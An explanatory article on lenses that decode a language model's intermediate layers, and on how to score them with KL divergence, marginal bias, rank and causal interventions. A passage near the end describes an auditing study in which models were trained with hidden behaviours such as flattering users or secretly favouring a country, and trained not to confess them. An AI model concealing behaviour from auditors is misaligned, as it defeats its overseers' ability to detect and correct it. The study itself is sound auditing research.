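# How to score a lens that reads a language model's intermediate layers: prediction metrics and causal tests

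## What is a lens, and what could it mean for one to be good?

A lens is a method for turning a language model's internal state partway through its computation into a ranked list of words. A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It computes those probabilities through dozens of layers, and each layer passes the next a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. A lens applied after layer 20 of 48 uses those numbers to rank the whole vocabulary, and researchers read the top-ranked words as a description of what the model has computed so far. Lenses belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how the insides of neural networks produce their behaviour.

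Different lenses give different words for the same layer. Choosing between them requires a score, and every score assumes some view of what a lens is for. A lens can be used to predict the model's output early or to describe the layer itself. The prediction and the description match in a model's last layers but can differ widely in the middle layers.

### The residual stream

The models in question, called transformers, work on tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. At each token position the model keeps a vector, the residual stream, which begins as little more than the identity of the token. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Part of the layer, the attention mechanism, brings in information from earlier positions; the rest works on one position at a time. Write $h_\ell$ for the value of the residual stream at layer $\ell$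 and one position (the hidden state), and $F_\ell$ for what the layer adds. Then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the vector to a standard size, a step called normalisation, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W_U$, the unembedding. The product is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and these make up the final distribution:

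$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)).$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, unroll the first equation to show what separates an intermediate layer from the output. The last hidden state is the intermediate one plus everything that later layers add:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k).$$

A lens keeps $h_\ell$ and puts something simpler in place of the later layers.

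### Three lenses

The crudest stand-in is nothing at all. Set the sum to zero, apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding to the intermediate state, and the result is the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens, using OpenAI's GPT-2. That model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the hidden states of its largest version have 1,600 numbers each. The same matrix converts tokens into hidden states at the input and hidden states into token scores at the output. Nostalgebraist applied the output conversion to the intermediate layers as well. The earliest layers often produced nonsense, and the next ones produced words of the right part of speech or register. Somewhere in the middle, a fairly good guess at the next token appeared, which later layers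 refined.

Nothing in the design guarantees that layers keep the same coordinates. A model could rotate the vector at every layer without losing information, which would make the logit lens useless. The post offers two reasons why GPT-2 does not rotate it this way. Each layer only adds to the vector, so leaving the coordinates alone is easiest to learn. The usual training penalty on large weights also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

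In the same post, nostalgebraist wrote that the logit lens gives "some of what is going on, not all of it". In one example, a passage uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma". The lens ranks the word poorly at that position until the very last layers, although the model must have kept some trace of the first "plasma" to copy it.

It also travelled badly to other models. On a sample passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from it before layer 21. They traced such failures to two causes. The additions made by later layers need not average out to zero, so leaving them out can hand the unembedding a vector unlike any it normally receives. Hidden states at different layers also drift apart in how they encode things: a feature may lie along one direction early on and along another at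 the end. Their tuned lens corrects the first problem with a learned constant vector $b_\ell$ and the second with a learned matrix $A_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)).$$

Each layer gets its own affine map, which consists of a matrix and a constant. Belrose and colleagues froze the model and trained the maps to minimise the KL divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the lens's output distribution and the model's final one. Training starts from the identity map and runs for about 250 steps of some 262,000 tokens each. They used the model's own output as the target because a probe trained on the true next word can pick up facts about language that the model never learned. Training a lens to imitate the model doesn't reward this, but the lens can still add information that the model learned and the layer doesn't contain.

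Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, working at the AI company Anthropic, obtained their map by measurement. Nudge the hidden state at position $t$ very slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the last hidden state at that position and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. For small nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and the table of proportions is a matrix, the Jacobian. The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendencies with the peculiarities of that prompt, so the team averaged over positions and over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each (the angle brackets stand for this average):

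$$J_\ell = \left\langle \partial h_L^{(t')} \big/ \partial h_\ell^{(t)} \right\rangle_{t'\ge t}, \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the averaging "the conceptual heart of the method", because it separates what the model is generally ready to put into words from what happens to affect the output in one context.

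The Jacobian lens has no target to fit, because no step in the procedure compares its readout with the model's output, although *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) calls computing $J_\ell$ "lens fitting". Because the average includes later positions, a word high on the lens's list is one that the hidden state makes more likely now or later. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to compare how different models recognise dangerous requests, therefore treats the readout as content the model could verbalise, not as a prediction of the next token.

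The three formulas differ only in what happens to the hidden state before the normalisation and unembedding. The newer lenses reduce to the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix in one, and when $A_\ell$ is the identity and $b_\ell$ is zero in the other.

| Lens | Map applied to $h_\ell$ | Where the map comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $h_\ell$ unchanged | No fitting |
| Tuned lens | $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ | Training to match the final distribution |
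| Jacobian lens | $J_\ell h_\ell$ | Average effect of small changes on present and later final states |

### A guess at the output or a report on the layer

*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the Hugging Face website, applies the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. From layer 15 upwards, the logit lens first gives words such as "been", "not" and "a"; "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens gives "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24, then shifts to "legs" and "claws". Although "been" is an acceptable continuation of the sentence and "Spiders" is not, "Spiders" is a far better account of what the model has to establish before it can finish the sentence.

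The difference is clearest when the answer depends on a hidden step. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) discusses the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The natural way to answer is to get from champagne to France, then from France to Paris. France is an intermediate concept, which the model must compute to reach its answer but which appears in neither the input nor the output.

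Suppose the hidden state at some middle layer encodes France and the request for a capital, and only later layers combine them. One lens ranks "Paris" first at that layer, and another ranks "France" first. The lens with "Paris" agrees with the final distribution, so it will score well on any test of agreement, but it misdescribes the layer because the model hasn't computed "Paris" yet. The lens supplied that last step itself, which a map trained on enough text to anticipate the output can easily do, since French things plus a question about capitals regularly lead to "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output in this way on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps.

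A faithful readout, by contrast, reports what the layer contains and the model later uses, without adding inferences of its own. For example, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the Jacobian lens's ranking, the sum 21 reaches the top first, 42 follows some layers later, and 49 gets there only in the final layers. A lens that gave 49 at every layer would predict the model's answer perfectly but show none of the intermediate steps.

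The gap also appears without multi-step reasoning. Nanda explains that when a model processes the name "Michael Jordan", it retrieves much of what it has stored about him at the token "Jordan", including basketball and Chicago, before either is relevant to the text. The word "basketball" is very unlikely to come next, so a lens that lists it there predicts the next token poorly even though it describes the model's intermediate state well.

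### Changing a hidden state to test a reading

A faithful readout must show information that the hidden state contains and that the model uses, but reading the state can establish only the first. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to both the logit lens and the tuned lens in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, because a decoded token is at most information that someone can recover from the state. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on presenting these tools to non-experts, describes how the logit lens can err in either direction. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information that the model relies on may never reach the top of the list.

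Testing for use takes an intervention. The researcher runs the model up to some layer, alters the hidden state there, lets the remaining layers run as usual and compares the new output with the old. The simplest alteration is ablation, the removal of a component or direction. If a concept corresponds to a direction $v$, ablation subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v.$$

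Lenses supply such directions. For the Jacobian lens, a token's direction is its row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$; for the logit lens, it is the token's row of $W_U$. A direction's causal influence is how much the output distribution changes when the direction is removed.

A researcher can also swap one direction for another. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the Jacobian lens lists "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged, the answer became 6. This is much better evidence that the model uses "spider" to reach its answer than the word's appearance in the list, because swapping an unused trace of "spider" would have left the answer at 8.

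Such unused traces do occur. The same team gave the model passages in Spanish without naming the language, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to continue the passage or to name a famous author who wrote in that language. Swapping the model's internal representation of Spanish for that of French changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. In the continuation task, the lens correctly read what the layer contained, but that content was not driving the output. The Jacobian lens also needs this check even though its map comes from causal effects, because those effects are averaged over general text and any one prompt may depart from the average.

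Interventions also complicate the champagne example. Nanda points out that the vector for Paris may be close to the vector for France plus a general "is a capital city" direction. If so, the model could represent Frenchness and the request for a capital in parallel and add them, without computing France before Paris. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for the Claude models, because in their middle layers swapping the intermediate concept redirected the answer more effectively than swapping the answer itself. But when Nanda's group repeated the test with their own questions on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and contained too many pairs like France and Paris. A model may not use the intermediate step that a researcher designed the prompt to require.

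### What a lens can be compared with

No one has a complete list of what a hidden state contains, so no score can check a readout against the layer directly. Researchers compare lenses with four other things:

1. **The final distribution.** At each layer, the researcher measures how closely the lens's distribution matches the model's own output, by KL divergence or by top-1 agreement, the share of positions where both put the same token first. Any text will do, and nobody has to label it.
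2. **The actual text.** Perplexity measures how surprising the real next token is under the lens's distribution. The model itself is often wrong about the next token, so a lens can match the model closely and still do badly here.
3. **A known intermediate concept.** The researcher writes prompts with a hidden step and checks whether the lens ranks that step near the top at some layer. This rewards "France" over "Paris", provided that the model really does pass through France.
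4. **The effect of an intervention.** The researcher ablates or swaps the directions that the lens picks out and measures what happens to the output. Of the four, only this one tests whether the model uses what the lens reads.

The choice among them can change whether a lens is judged good. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* judged the Jacobian lens by how well it recovered the model's next token, found it worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, and counted that as a failure. Gurnee and colleagues also found that their lens matched the output poorly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they called this "a feature rather than a defect".

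## What does KL divergence to the final distribution measure?

KL divergence measures the average extra surprise from expecting the lens's probabilities when the tokens actually follow the model's. The surprise when a token with predicted probability $q$ occurs is $-\log q$. Papers report it in bits, using base-2 logarithms, or in nats, using natural logarithms. A token with probability 1/8 carries three bits of surprise, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

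Write $p$ for the final distribution at one position and $q$ for the lens's distribution there. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}=\sum_v p(v)\,[-\log q(v)]-\sum_v p(v)\,[-\log p(v)].$$

The first sum on the right is the average surprise of someone who expects $q$ while the model generates tokens from $p$. The formula then subtracts the average surprise of someone who expects $p$, which is the lowest average any forecaster can achieve. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. Researchers usually average it over many positions and plot the average for each layer.

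Models split text into tokens differently, so some comparisons divide KL by the number of bytes rather than tokens. Belrose and colleagues did this when they applied a tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, the LLaMA lens had a KL at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on chat dialogues they found no significant difference. An English token averages roughly four bytes, so 0.3 bits per byte is a little over one bit per token.

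### Why the direction matters

Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the score and can change which lens scores better. Suppose the model splits most of its probability between "the" and "a" and gives "purple" almost none. A narrow lens puts nearly all its probability on "the", while a broad lens spreads its probability almost evenly.

| | "the" | "a" | "purple" | KL(final ‖ lens), nats | KL(lens ‖ final), nats |
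|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | |
| Narrow lens | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Broad lens | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.89 |

KL(final ‖ lens) weights each token by the model's probability. The narrow lens gives 0.01 to "a", which the model would choose almost half the time, and this underestimate accounts for nearly all of the lens's divergence. KL(lens ‖ final) weights each token by the lens's probability, so the underestimate of "a" hardly counts, while the probability that the broad lens gives to "purple" adds to its divergence. Belrose and colleagues train and evaluate the tuned lens with KL(final ‖ lens), which has become the usual choice.

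In this direction, KL divergence penalizes hedging only lightly. If a lens puts half its probability on tokens to which the model gives none, and divides the other half in the model's own proportions, it loses exactly one bit. For example, a lens that gives "France" half its probability when the model's final prediction is "Paris" may lose only one bit. If it gives "France" 99.9 per cent, it loses about ten.

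### Why the best possible lens still scores above zero

A lens reads one hidden state at one position. Later layers add information from other positions through attention, and no lens can recover that information before it is added.

A model might complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Japan is" with "Tokyo", each with near certainty. At the input layer, both prompts have the same hidden state at the final "is", so any lens must return the same distribution for both. If the prompts are equally common, the best it can do is give each city a probability of one half, which leaves a KL divergence of about one bit per prompt. A better lens would not help, because the country's name is still stored at a different position.

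In general, the lens with the lowest possible KL at a layer returns the average of the final distributions over all contexts that lead to the same hidden state. Real lenses score worse because an affine map can't do all the computation that the remaining layers do. A high KL in an early layer can therefore mean that information is missing, that the model hasn't finished computing with it, or that the lens reads the state badly, and KL alone can't distinguish these causes.

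### A lens that ignores its input

What counts as a high score? One useful reference point is a lens that never looks at the hidden state and returns the same distribution every time. Its best choice is the model's average output. Let $p_c$ be the final distribution in context $c$, let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_c$ over the dataset, and let $\mathbb{E}_c$ stand for that averaging. The score of this constant lens is

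$$\mathbb{E}_c\,\mathrm{KL}(p_c\,\|\,\bar p)=\mathbb{E}_c\sum_v p_c(v)\log p_c(v)-\sum_v \bar p(v)\log\bar p(v)=H(\bar p)-\mathbb{E}_c H(p_c).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average surprise, under a distribution, of tokens drawn from it. The right-hand side is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the next token, on average. This is the mutual information $I(C;V)$ between the context $C$ and the next token $V$, where $V$ is drawn from the model's own distribution.

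Two contexts are enough to work it through. Suppose they are equally likely, with final distributions $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$ over two tokens. The average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and in either context the constant lens scores

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.529-0.161=0.368\ \text{nats},$$

or 0.531 bits. A lens that scores 0.3 nats on this dataset has extracted very little from the hidden state, even though 0.3 looks like a small number. A lens that scores 0.5 is doing worse than one that reads nothing.

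By the same algebra, the lowest score any lens can reach at layer $\ell$ is $I(C;V)-I(h_\ell;V)$, the baseline minus the information the hidden state carries about the next token. A KL curve is therefore easiest to interpret as a distance below the baseline. The baseline has to come from the same model and text, because it is larger when the model is more confident and when the text is varied rather than a set of similar questions.

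The baseline would be useful for interpreting the figures in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026). Lopardo and colleagues trained tuned lenses on two versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model. One version uses weight tying, meaning that a single matrix both turns tokens into vectors and scores tokens at the output. The other uses a separate matrix for each task. At the input layer, the lens's KL divergence was about 9.2 bits for the tied model and 7.0 for the untied one. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that training shapes the shared matrix mainly for output, which leaves the early layers with vectors that are harder to align with the output.

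Missing context cannot explain the gap, because both models have only the current token at the input layer. A tuned lens can ignore its input by setting its matrix to zero and relying on its constant vector, so a fully trained one should never score much above the baseline. If the baseline for the tied model is below 9.2 bits, its lens was not fully trained, and that accounts for some of the gap. Giving both lenses the same number of training steps, as Lopardo and colleagues did, would not rule this out, because a lens initialized to the identity map on a tied model starts out badly, predicting that the current token will repeat.

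The baseline also affects how to interpret a tuned lens's predictions in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that these predictions are mostly very common tokens. Frequent tokens dominate the KL loss, so the lens might have failed to learn the others. The paper tested this by masking the loss on high-frequency tokens, and concluded that the common tokens reflect information in the early layers rather than a bias of the lens. "Information" may be too strong a word. A lens that gets little relevant information from a layer does best by returning something close to $\bar p$, whose most probable tokens are common ones, so common tokens would rank highest even if the layer held nothing relevant about the context.

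### Marginal bias

A different score, the marginal bias, compares the two distributions after averaging each over the dataset. Let $q_c$ be the lens's distribution in context $c$, $\bar q$ its average over the dataset, and $\bar p$ the same average for the model's final distribution. The marginal bias is $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q)$, which is zero when the lens gives each token, on average, the same probability as the model does.

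Marginal bias can never exceed the average KL. To see why, imagine drawing a context at random and then a token, once from the model and once from the lens. The KL divergence between these two joint distributions over context and token is the average KL, and it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\,\mathrm{KL}(p_c\,\|\,q_c)=\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q)+\sum_v\bar p(v)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(c\mid v)\,\|\,Q(c\mid v)\big).$$

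$P(c\mid v)$ is the probability that the context was $c$, given that the model produced token $v$, and $Q(c\mid v)$ is the same probability for the lens. The last term cannot be negative, so the bias is at most the average KL. Averaging two sets of distributions before comparing them cannot increase the KL between them, a property called joint convexity.

A large bias therefore shows that the lens matches the final distribution poorly, because the average KL must be at least as large, but a small bias is only weak evidence that it matches well. The constant lens that returns $\bar p$ has a bias of exactly zero, although it ignores its input. A lens can even have zero bias while being wrong in every context. In the two-context example, a lens that outputs $(0.1, 0.9)$ where the model outputs $(0.9, 0.1)$, and the reverse in the other context, also averages to $(0.5, 0.5)$. Its bias is zero,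 but its average KL is 1.76 nats, nearly five times that of the constant lens.

Belrose and colleagues introduced marginal bias as a criticism of the logit lens. They measured a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even though they helped the lens by running the model's last transformer layer on the intermediate state before the unembedding. For comparison, they measured a bias of 0.0068 bits between the final distributions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

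The contrast shows that the logit lens was badly off in GPT-Neo, since its average KL at those layers must have been at least 4 to 5 bits. The Pythia figure shows a weakness of the metric, because marginal bias hardly distinguishes the two models even though the larger one has 75 times as many parameters and predicts text much better. Matching how often each token comes up is one of the easiest things for a language model to learn. A lens can learn it easily too. The tuned lens had a much lower bias than the logit lens in GPT-Neo, and a learned constant can remove much of the bias without helping the lens read the hidden state.

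### Can a sequence of readouts be a belief being updated?

Belrose and colleagues argue that if a lens is biased, its changes from layer to layer cannot be read as updates to the model's beliefs. A rational forecaster's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction, because the forecaster could have moved already. Anyone who can predict the direction can also make money by betting against the forecaster. Suppose the logit lens gives a certain token an average probability of 0.01 at layer 10, while the final distribution gives it 0.05 on average. A ticket that pays one dollar when that token comes next would cost one cent at the lens's odds and be worth five. Buying one at every position makes a profit that grows without limit.

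As a refutation, the argument holds up. If the readout at some layer were the best estimate of the final distribution given the hidden state there, its average over all contexts would have to equal the average final distribution, whatever the hidden state contained. The bias would be zero. A bias of 4 to 5 bits is incompatible with that. (The profit in real text also requires that the model's average output match the actual frequencies of tokens, which large models come close to.)

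A lens can have no marginal bias and still not report coherent beliefs, as the reversed lens in the two-context example shows. Always betting on the same token makes no money against this lens, since both tokens come up as often as it predicts overall, but a gambler who looks at each readout and bets the other way wins easily. Marginal bias misses this kind of failure because it pools all positions together. To support the belief reading, a lens would have to pass a stricter test. For example, across all the positions where it gives a token a probability of 0.3, the model's final probability for that token should also average 0.3. Even a lens that carries no information about the text can pass this test. The constant lens does, and its readout is a coherent belief for someone who has not seen the text.

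The model doesn't use the logit lens's readout. It passes the hidden state to the next layer, which may use different coordinates. Bias at layer 10 is therefore evidence that the lens translates the hidden state poorly, and doesn't show that the model is irrational. The argument also doesn't apply to a lens that makes no forecast, such as the Jacobian lens as *Silent Alarm* interprets it.

### Values from 2026

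Recent measurements suggest that the logit lens matches the model's output only at the very end of the network. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) computed KL(final ‖ lens) at every layer of five open models: four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 500 prompts from BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages, and measured at the position where the answer begins. In every model, the median KL fell to within 0.1 nats of zero only in the last one to three layers.

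That is a fairly strict threshold. A KL of 0.1 nats guarantees that the lens and the model differ by at most 22 percentage points on the probability of any token or group of tokens. The baseline is also low. The instructions tell the model to reply only "true" or "false", and if it always chose between two tokens, a lens that gave each of them 50% regardless of the input would average at most 0.69 nats. A KL of one or two nats might be respectable on varied text, but on these prompts it would be worse than that constant guess.

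In the same experiment, Chlenski and colleagues also tracked just the difference between the lens's scores for "true" and "false". In the second half of the layers, this difference began to separate the questions whose correct answer was "true" from the others, most cleanly in Llama and the largest Qwen model. Some information about the answer was therefore readable well before the last three layers, while KL was still above the threshold. KL stayed high because it compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so it also depends on how confident the lens is and how much probability it gives to tokens that are not answers.

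Researchers also use KL curves to compare architectures. *Lngram* (2026) adds a memory for short token sequences to a language model. The model with this memory had a higher logit-lens KL than a comparison model at layer 1 and a lower one at most middle and later layers. The researchers infer that information relevant to the prediction enters the network earlier. That may be right, but the same curve would appear if the new design only made the coordinates of the middle layers more similar to those of the last layer. A less confident final distribution would also lower the curve, by lowering the baseline.

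In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) plotted tuned lens curves for Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-7B, three models that take both images and text. They followed the recipe of Belrose and colleagues, training the lenses on one part of the Pile, a large collection of text, and evaluating them on 16.4 million tokens from another. The curves therefore measure performance on ordinary text, but they then applied the lenses to questions about images, such as whether a picture contains a bicycle. A good curve on the Pile is only indirect evidence that a lens works on such questions.

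Their main experiment tested what else the readouts contain. For each image, they collected the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer and trained a simple classifier on them. When the question was about something else, the classifier for Qwen3-VL-8B could still tell whether a photograph contained a person 75 per cent of the time. The final scores for "yes" and "no" gave 50 per cent, which is chance. Part of the advantage comes from having more numbers, since an equally long list of the model's highest final scores reached 73 per cent. Still, KL counts every difference between an intermediate readout and the final distribution as error, although some of these differences carry information about the image.

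### When the model is nearly certain

If the final distribution puts almost all its probability on one token $v^*$, KL(final ‖ lens) is roughly $-\log q(v^*)$, which doesn't depend on how the lens divides the remaining probability among other tokens. A lens that gives $v^*$ a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 nats, and one that gives it a hundred-millionth scores 18.4. Because the score has no upper limit, a few bad positions can dominate an average. If 99 positions score 0.05 nats and one scores 18.4, the mean is 0.23. The median that Chlenski and colleagues report avoids this problem, but it can't be compared directly with the mutual-information baseline, which is a mean.

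The score becomes infinite when a computer rounds a tiny probability down to zero. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports this problem with a related measurement, the KL between a model's predictions for two uses of an ambiguous word. Values in the final layers were extreme for Qwen2.5-32B and non-finite for Llama-3.2-3B, so the analysis had to use ranks instead. Mathematically, softmax never gives exactly zero, so working with log probabilities throughout prevents most infinities, though it doesn't make the large values more stable.

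In a study of written reasoning, *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) used KL to measure how far a model's answer distribution moves when the answer can no longer draw directly on the prompt. In a model trained to repair code, whose answers had become nearly deterministic, the KL depended strongly on the answer's entropy, rising with it over part of the range and falling elsewhere. Jia and colleagues concluded that a large value could partly reflect the instability of comparing two sharply peaked distributions, and they made a gradient-based measure their main one. Scoring a lens with KL involves the same arithmetic, and the final distribution is most peaked on prompts with one short correct answer, which are popular in lens research.

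### Looking for disagreement

In one application, a high KL is the desired result. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring one country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then tried to identify each behaviour with various tools. One tool ran 50 fixed prompts through Llama 3.3 70B and applied the logit lens at layer 50 of 80. It showed the agent only the positions where the KL between the lens's distribution and the final layer's was above 12.

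The reason for such a filter is that a model concealing something may represent it in the middle layers and suppress it before the output. Where the lens and the output agree, the lens gives an auditor no additional information. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the threshold by trying every whole number from 1 to 15 on 12 models set aside for this, and checking how often the remaining readouts pointed to the true behaviour. Lower thresholds kept too many positions where the two predictions were similar, and higher ones discarded too many informative positions.

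They do not give the unit or the direction of the KL, and the unit matters at this size. If the model is sure of its next token, a KL of 12 bits means the lens gave that token a probability of about 1 in 4,000, while 12 nats means about 1 in 160,000.

The tool was of little use to the agent on any type of target model. This doesn't necessarily mean the filter is at fault, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to use tools whose output contained good evidence. But the filter can't distinguish a concealed thought from a mistranslated hidden state, since both can make the lens differ from the output and produce a high KL. In GPT-Neo, bias alone put the logit lens at least 4 to 5 bits from the output at most layers, without any concealment.

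## What do top-1 agreement and rank scores show, and how can they be fooled?

Top-1 agreement depends only on which token comes first, and ignores how probable it is. Let $p_i$ be the final distribution at position $i$ and $q_i$ the lens's distribution there. Over $N$ positions,

$$\text{top-1 agreement}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\arg\max_v q_i(v)=\arg\max_v p_i(v)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two top tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. One terrible position in a hundred can lower this score by only a hundredth, whereas in an average KL it may outweigh all the others. The score also doesn't penalise overconfidence. Doubling every logit makes a distribution more sharply peaked but leaves the order of the tokens unchanged.

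Top-1 agreement and KL can put the same two lenses in opposite orders:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | KL(final ‖ lens), nats | Same top token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | | |
| Lens 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.022 | No |
| Lens 2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.607 | Yes |

Lens 1 gives every token nearly the right probability but reverses the order of two that were almost tied. Lens 2 gives token B an eighth of the probability it should have and still gets a perfect score.

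How small an error can change the top token? If the model's two most probable tokens have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the lens with the lowest KL that no longer prefers the first gives both the same probability, $(p_1+p_2)/2$. Its KL is

$$p_1\ln\frac{2p_1}{p_1+p_2}+p_2\ln\frac{2p_2}{p_1+p_2}.$$

For the model in the table, this comes to 0.006 nats. For a model that gives its top token a probability of 0.95 and its second 0.02, it is 0.57 nats, about a hundred times as much. Many of a lens's misses on open-ended text may therefore be near-ties that hardly matter. When a prompt has one obvious answer, a lens can differ greatly from the final distribution and still match the model's top token every time.

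Top-1 agreement also scores every miss as zero. Belrose and colleagues found that in two open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often ranks the input token first in more than half of the layers. Repeating the input token this way scores the same as choosing a close synonym of the right answer.

### Ranks and precision at k

A rank score gives partial credit based on $r$, the position of the model's most probable token in the lens's ranking, where 1 is the top. Researchers report the median of $r$ or the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of $1/r$.

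A rank score depends heavily on which average is used. Suppose the ranks at four positions are 1, 2, 4 and 1,000. The mean rank is 252, the median is 3 and the mean reciprocal rank is 0.44. Dropping from first place to second lowers the reciprocal rank by 0.5, about as much as dropping from second place to the bottom of the vocabulary, so the mean reciprocal rank behaves much like top-1 agreement. The median isn't affected by how bad the worst ranks are, as long as they make up less than half of the positions.

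*Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) scores in the other direction, starting from the lens's top token. Precision at $k$ checks whether that token is among the model's $k$ most probable tokens, and at $k=1$ this is top-1 agreement. The paper also uses surprisal, $-\log p(v)$, where $p(v)$ is the probability the model gives the lens's top token $v$. When the top tokens differ, surprisal is low if the model still gives $v$ a high probability and high if it gives $v$ almost none.

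The direction of the comparison matters for a lens that reports intermediate steps. In the champagne example, suppose a lens lists "France" first and "Paris" second. The model's answer has rank 2, which is a very good score, but precision at 10 is zero at that position unless "France" is among the model's ten most likely next tokens. Neither score rewards the lens for listing "France", though the rank score is only slightly worse for it.

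### Two methods from 2023 and their scores

Yom Din and colleagues tested a close relative of the tuned lens, developed at the same time. For each layer, they used linear regression to fit a matrix that maps the intermediate hidden state as closely as possible to the final hidden state. They did not train it to match the final distribution. They fitted the matrices on one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 3,000 more.

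In the 48-layer GPT-2, precision at 1 in the early layers was between 28 and 45 per cent, and precision at 10 was between 62 and 82 per cent. Up to layer 44, the matrix beat the logit lens by more than 20 points at $k=1$. Yom Din and colleagues concluded from the early scores that early hidden states often approximate the final prediction well. Precision at 10 is weak evidence for this, because a comma or "the" is among the ten likeliest tokens in many contexts, and a lens can score by naming the same common token every time. Beating the logit lens doesn't rule this out, because a lens that always gave one common word would probably have beaten it in the first ten layers of BERT, a model that fills in blanks. The logit lens's precision in those layers was close to zero at every $k$ tested.

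Precision can also understate how much a readout gets right. One test sentence was "aldridge had shoulder surgery in", followed by a blank. From layer 12 of 24, the fitted matrix's top five predictions were the years 2006 to 2010, while BERT's own top five were all months. The readout scores zero at $k=1$ and $k=5$, although it shows that the hidden state at layer 12 already indicated that a date should fill the blank.

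Top-1 agreement is exactly the right measure for "early exit", which means stopping the computation partway and outputting the lens's token to save time. It doesn't matter for this use what the layer contains. In a 24-layer GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues could skip about 3.3 layers on average with their lens and keep 95 per cent agreement, compared with 1.4 layers with the logit lens.

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether one hidden state also determines tokens further ahead. For example, in "Madison Square Garden is located in", the state at "in" leads to "New", but can "York" be read from it as well? They trained linear maps to predict the later token, and also transplanted the hidden state into an unrelated prompt and let the rest of the model run. Transplanting it into a prompt of ten vectors trained for the purpose worked best. They scored every method by precision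 at $k$ and surprisal against the output of GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer open model.

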